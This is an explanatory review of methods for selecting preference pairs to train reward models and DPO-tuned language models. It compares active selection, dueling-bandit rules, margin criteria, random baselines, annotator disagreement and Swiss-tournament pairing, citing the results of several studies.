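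That tenfold saving overstates the value of picking pairs well, because the offline method collects all its choices on responses from the original model, while the new method updates the language model after every 64 choices. A fairer comparison is with the team's own version that also updates continually but picks two of the sixteen responses at random. Selection by disagreement beat that version too, but the tenfold figure does not measure that margin. The projected saving of 1,000 times, at a million choices, comes from extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the choices with the exact Bradley–Terry formula and also judged the final results.

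Shen and colleagues chose batches of pairs by D-optimal design, the determinant criterion also used for schedules. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two rules from classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results. The same number of labels gave even better results when annotators could compare answers to different prompts, which links prompts that same-prompt votes leave unconnected.

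Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such designs depend on how wide a confidence interval is and not on where it lies. An interval of 2 to 6 for the reward gap between two responses is wide but shows which one wins, while a narrower interval of −0.5 to 0.7 does not. Their rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. Suppose 100 pairs each test a different feature, 99 with a reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their rule needs about 200 labels to get every winner right, while a rule based on width needs about 10,000 because it measures all the pairs as precisely as the hardest one.

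The argument is sound for their goal of predicting the winner of every pair in a fixed pool, because near-ties are then the most useful pairs to ask about. But training doesn't require every pair to be ordered correctly, since it usually does little harm when a reward model misorders two almost equally good responses. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) aim their queries at the reward differences that matter most for improving the language model, which is closer to what a developer wants.

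### Dueling bandits and large quality gaps

A dueling bandit algorithm repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best option without wasting many comparisons on poor ones. Many researchers have treated preference collection as a dueling bandit problem in which the options are a prompt's candidate responses.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the approach produces good training data. Thirty open-weight models answered each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. A selection rule then chose one pair of responses per prompt, and an LLM judge scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The team used each resulting dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

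The table gives the gains over the starting model. DPO scores are averages over four benchmarks, and reward-model scores come from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Melikidze and colleagues regard differences below 0.008 in DPO scores and below 0.02 in reward-model scores as noise.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
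| InfoMax (bandit) | The most uncertain result | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (bandit) | Two responses that might be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (bandit) | A strong response and its most dangerous rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible quality gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
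| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

All three bandit rules did worse than random selection at choosing pairs for DPO. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as they are designed to, and so filled the dataset with pairs of strong answers. DPO raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, so when both are good, much of the training probably pushes the model away from a good answer.

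The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs with a large gap between the responses, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset. Random selection was also competitive for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that variety matters more there than the size of the gap.

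Much of the DPO gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where DeltaUCB gained 0.281 and random selection gained 0.077. On school mathematics the gains were 0.040 and 0.024. LLM judges score AlpacaEval 2 and also labelled the training pairs, so part of the improvement may reflect preferences that such judges share. The method also reduces only the number of labels, because thirty models still have to answer every prompt before the rule can choose a pair. This makes sense when experts do the labelling, but much less so when a cheap judge does.

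### Large margins or small ones

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) notes that several methods instead favour small reward margins, on the intuition that models learn more from ambiguous comparisons. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) resolves most of the conflict by pointing out that the two groups measure different margins. Studies that favour large margins use the scores of a separate reward model, while some that favour small ones use the implicit rewards of the language model being trained.

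Huang and colleagues subtract one from the other:

$$M = |r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)| - |\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$$

A pair scores highly if one response is much better than the other and the language model does not yet distinguish between them. Training two models on the top-scoring 40% of an existing dataset gave better results than training them on 40% chosen by either criterion alone or at random. A reward model had already labelled every pair, so the method reduced the amount of training data but not the amount of labelling.

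The absolute values protect against bad labels. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. The pair scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, but without the absolute values it would score 11.7 and be selected for training.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the language model keeps generating new responses for a judge to compare. The prompts came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and from UltraFeedback. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The active method picked the prompts on which the language model was least certain, and then the pairs with the largest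 implicit margin. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model. In the harmlessness test, some of its runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The differences were far smaller for stronger models.

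This null result is compatible with the success of large gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. A large implicit margin means that the language model already separates the two responses, so by Huang and colleagues' reasoning the pair is a poor choice. *Less is More* (2025) also finds that implicit margins correlate only weakly with margins from outside reward models, so Oh and colleagues' method may seldom have found real quality gaps. Their data probably also contained fewer such gaps, because one model wrote all the candidates for a prompt, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of very different sizes. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and they leave open whether the result holds for models ten or more times larger.

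Random pairs are a sensible default when all the candidate responses come from one capable model. When the candidates vary in quality and labels are expensive, it is worth trying pairs with a large gap in quality, at least for DPO.

### Noisy votes and divided annotators

Close pairs are also harder to label. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026), in *SABER-MATH*, asked which of two mathematics problems was more relevant to a third. Each query problem had 150 candidates, ranked by an LLM judge's pairwise verdicts. Two of the researchers, both with experience of mathematical olympiads, labelled 200 pairs between them:

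| Distance between the two candidates in the ranking | LLM judge agrees with a person | The two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| At least 25 places | 82.8% | 75.0% |
| At least 50 places | 86.3% | 85.7% |

Only 20 of the pairs have labels from both people, so the last column is based on very few cases. The judge's figures are more reliable, but they understate how hard close pairs are because the first row also includes distant pairs. If the 200 pairs were drawn at random, about 70% of them were at least 25 places apart, which implies agreement of roughly 67% on the closer pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

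Low agreement can have two causes that call for different remedies. Suppose 100 people split evenly between two responses. They may see no difference and pick at random, or half may want blunt advice and the other half gentle advice. The developer can tell which is true by asking the same people again later, with the order of the responses swapped. People with a real preference will nearly always repeat their first choice, while people who pick at random will repeat it about half the time.

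More labels average out random noise, although labeling an easier pair is usually a better use of the money. If annotators disagree because their preferences differ, more labels only measure more exactly how many prefer each response. When annotators are evenly split, a reward model with one score per response scores the pair as a tie, which matches nobody's preference. When most of them share one preference, it treats that preference as everyone's. The developer then needs to record who voted or train separate rewards for different users. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats diverse preferences as a separate problem from choosing informative pairs.

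When Georgiev and colleagues asked an LLM judge each question five times and took the majority verdict, the judge agreed with the human labels 77.5% of the time, no more often than with a single verdict. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than random variation in the judge's verdicts.

A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% will keep selecting pairs that divide voters, because their predictions stay near 50% no matter how many votes are collected. Selecting pairs on which reward models disagree is safer, because once the models have all learned that a pair splits evenly, their predictions match and the rule stops selecting that pair.

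### Where a Swiss tournament fits

Tournament pairing works for the ranking in *SABER-MATH*. Georgiev and colleagues built this benchmark for search systems that retrieve mathematics problems, and they needed a relevance score for each of the 150 candidates for a query. Pairing suits this task because the same candidates recur throughout, the question stays the same, and the goal is to rank those candidates.

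Comparing every pair would take 11,175 judgments per query, or more than 11 million for the benchmark's 1,000 queries. The team ran 20 Swiss rounds instead, with 75 comparisons in each, for a total of 1,500 per query. The first round pairs candidates at random. In each later round, the program starts with the candidate that has the fewest wins and works up. It pairs each candidate with an unpaired opponent it has not yet met, choosing the one with the closest number of wins. The team then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the judgments to score the candidates, and uses win counts only for pairing.

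With 1,500 judgments, Swiss pairing ordered about 700 of the 11,175 pairs (6%) differently from the full round robin. Its ranking agreed with the human labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the round robin and 75.6% for random pairs with the same number of judgments. The lead over random pairs is about five of the 200 human judgments, which is weak evidence that Swiss pairing is better, but there is much stronger evidence that 1,500 judgments can stand in for 11,175.

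A developer could run the same tournament among 150 responses to one prompt to find the best one. But a reward model would usually learn more if the 1,500 judgments were spread across 1,500 different prompts.

### Reusing chosen pairs

Preference datasets often stay in use longer than the model they were made for, and pairs that work well for one purpose can work badly for another. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DeltaQwen gave the best DPO results but by far the worst reward model. It also did badly when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO, although large random datasets did well with both. They attribute DeltaQwen's poor results to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. DeltaQwen is a fixed rule, so the failure came from narrow data rather than adaptive selection. The adaptive methods DRTS and DeltaUCB did well with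 all three training methods and for reward models.

If the rule for choosing pairs depends on the model in training, the chosen pairs may not suit other models. The measure that Huang and colleagues propose includes the model's implicit margin, so a pair that was valuable for one model may be useless for another that already separates the two responses. This problem may be small for closely related models. *Less is More* found a strong correlation between the implicit margins of two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

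Adaptive data also weaken statistical guarantees. The confidence bounds that Zhao and Jun use hold only if earlier votes did not influence which pairs people labelled. Their first algorithm therefore ends by collecting fresh labels for every pair it chose in its main phase and fitting the final reward model to those labels alone, which roughly doubles the number of labels for that phase. Their simpler greedy rule skips this step and reuses its adaptive labels.

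A developer cannot use the chosen pairs to estimate how often people prefer longer answers, or how accurate a reward model is on ordinary traffic, because the selection rule decided which cases to include. Reweighting cannot correct this if the rule always takes the top-scoring pair. As on a leaderboard, a simple precaution is to choose some pairs at random, perhaps a tenth, and mark them as such. Keeping the unchosen responses also lets the next developer select new pairs without generating all the responses again.
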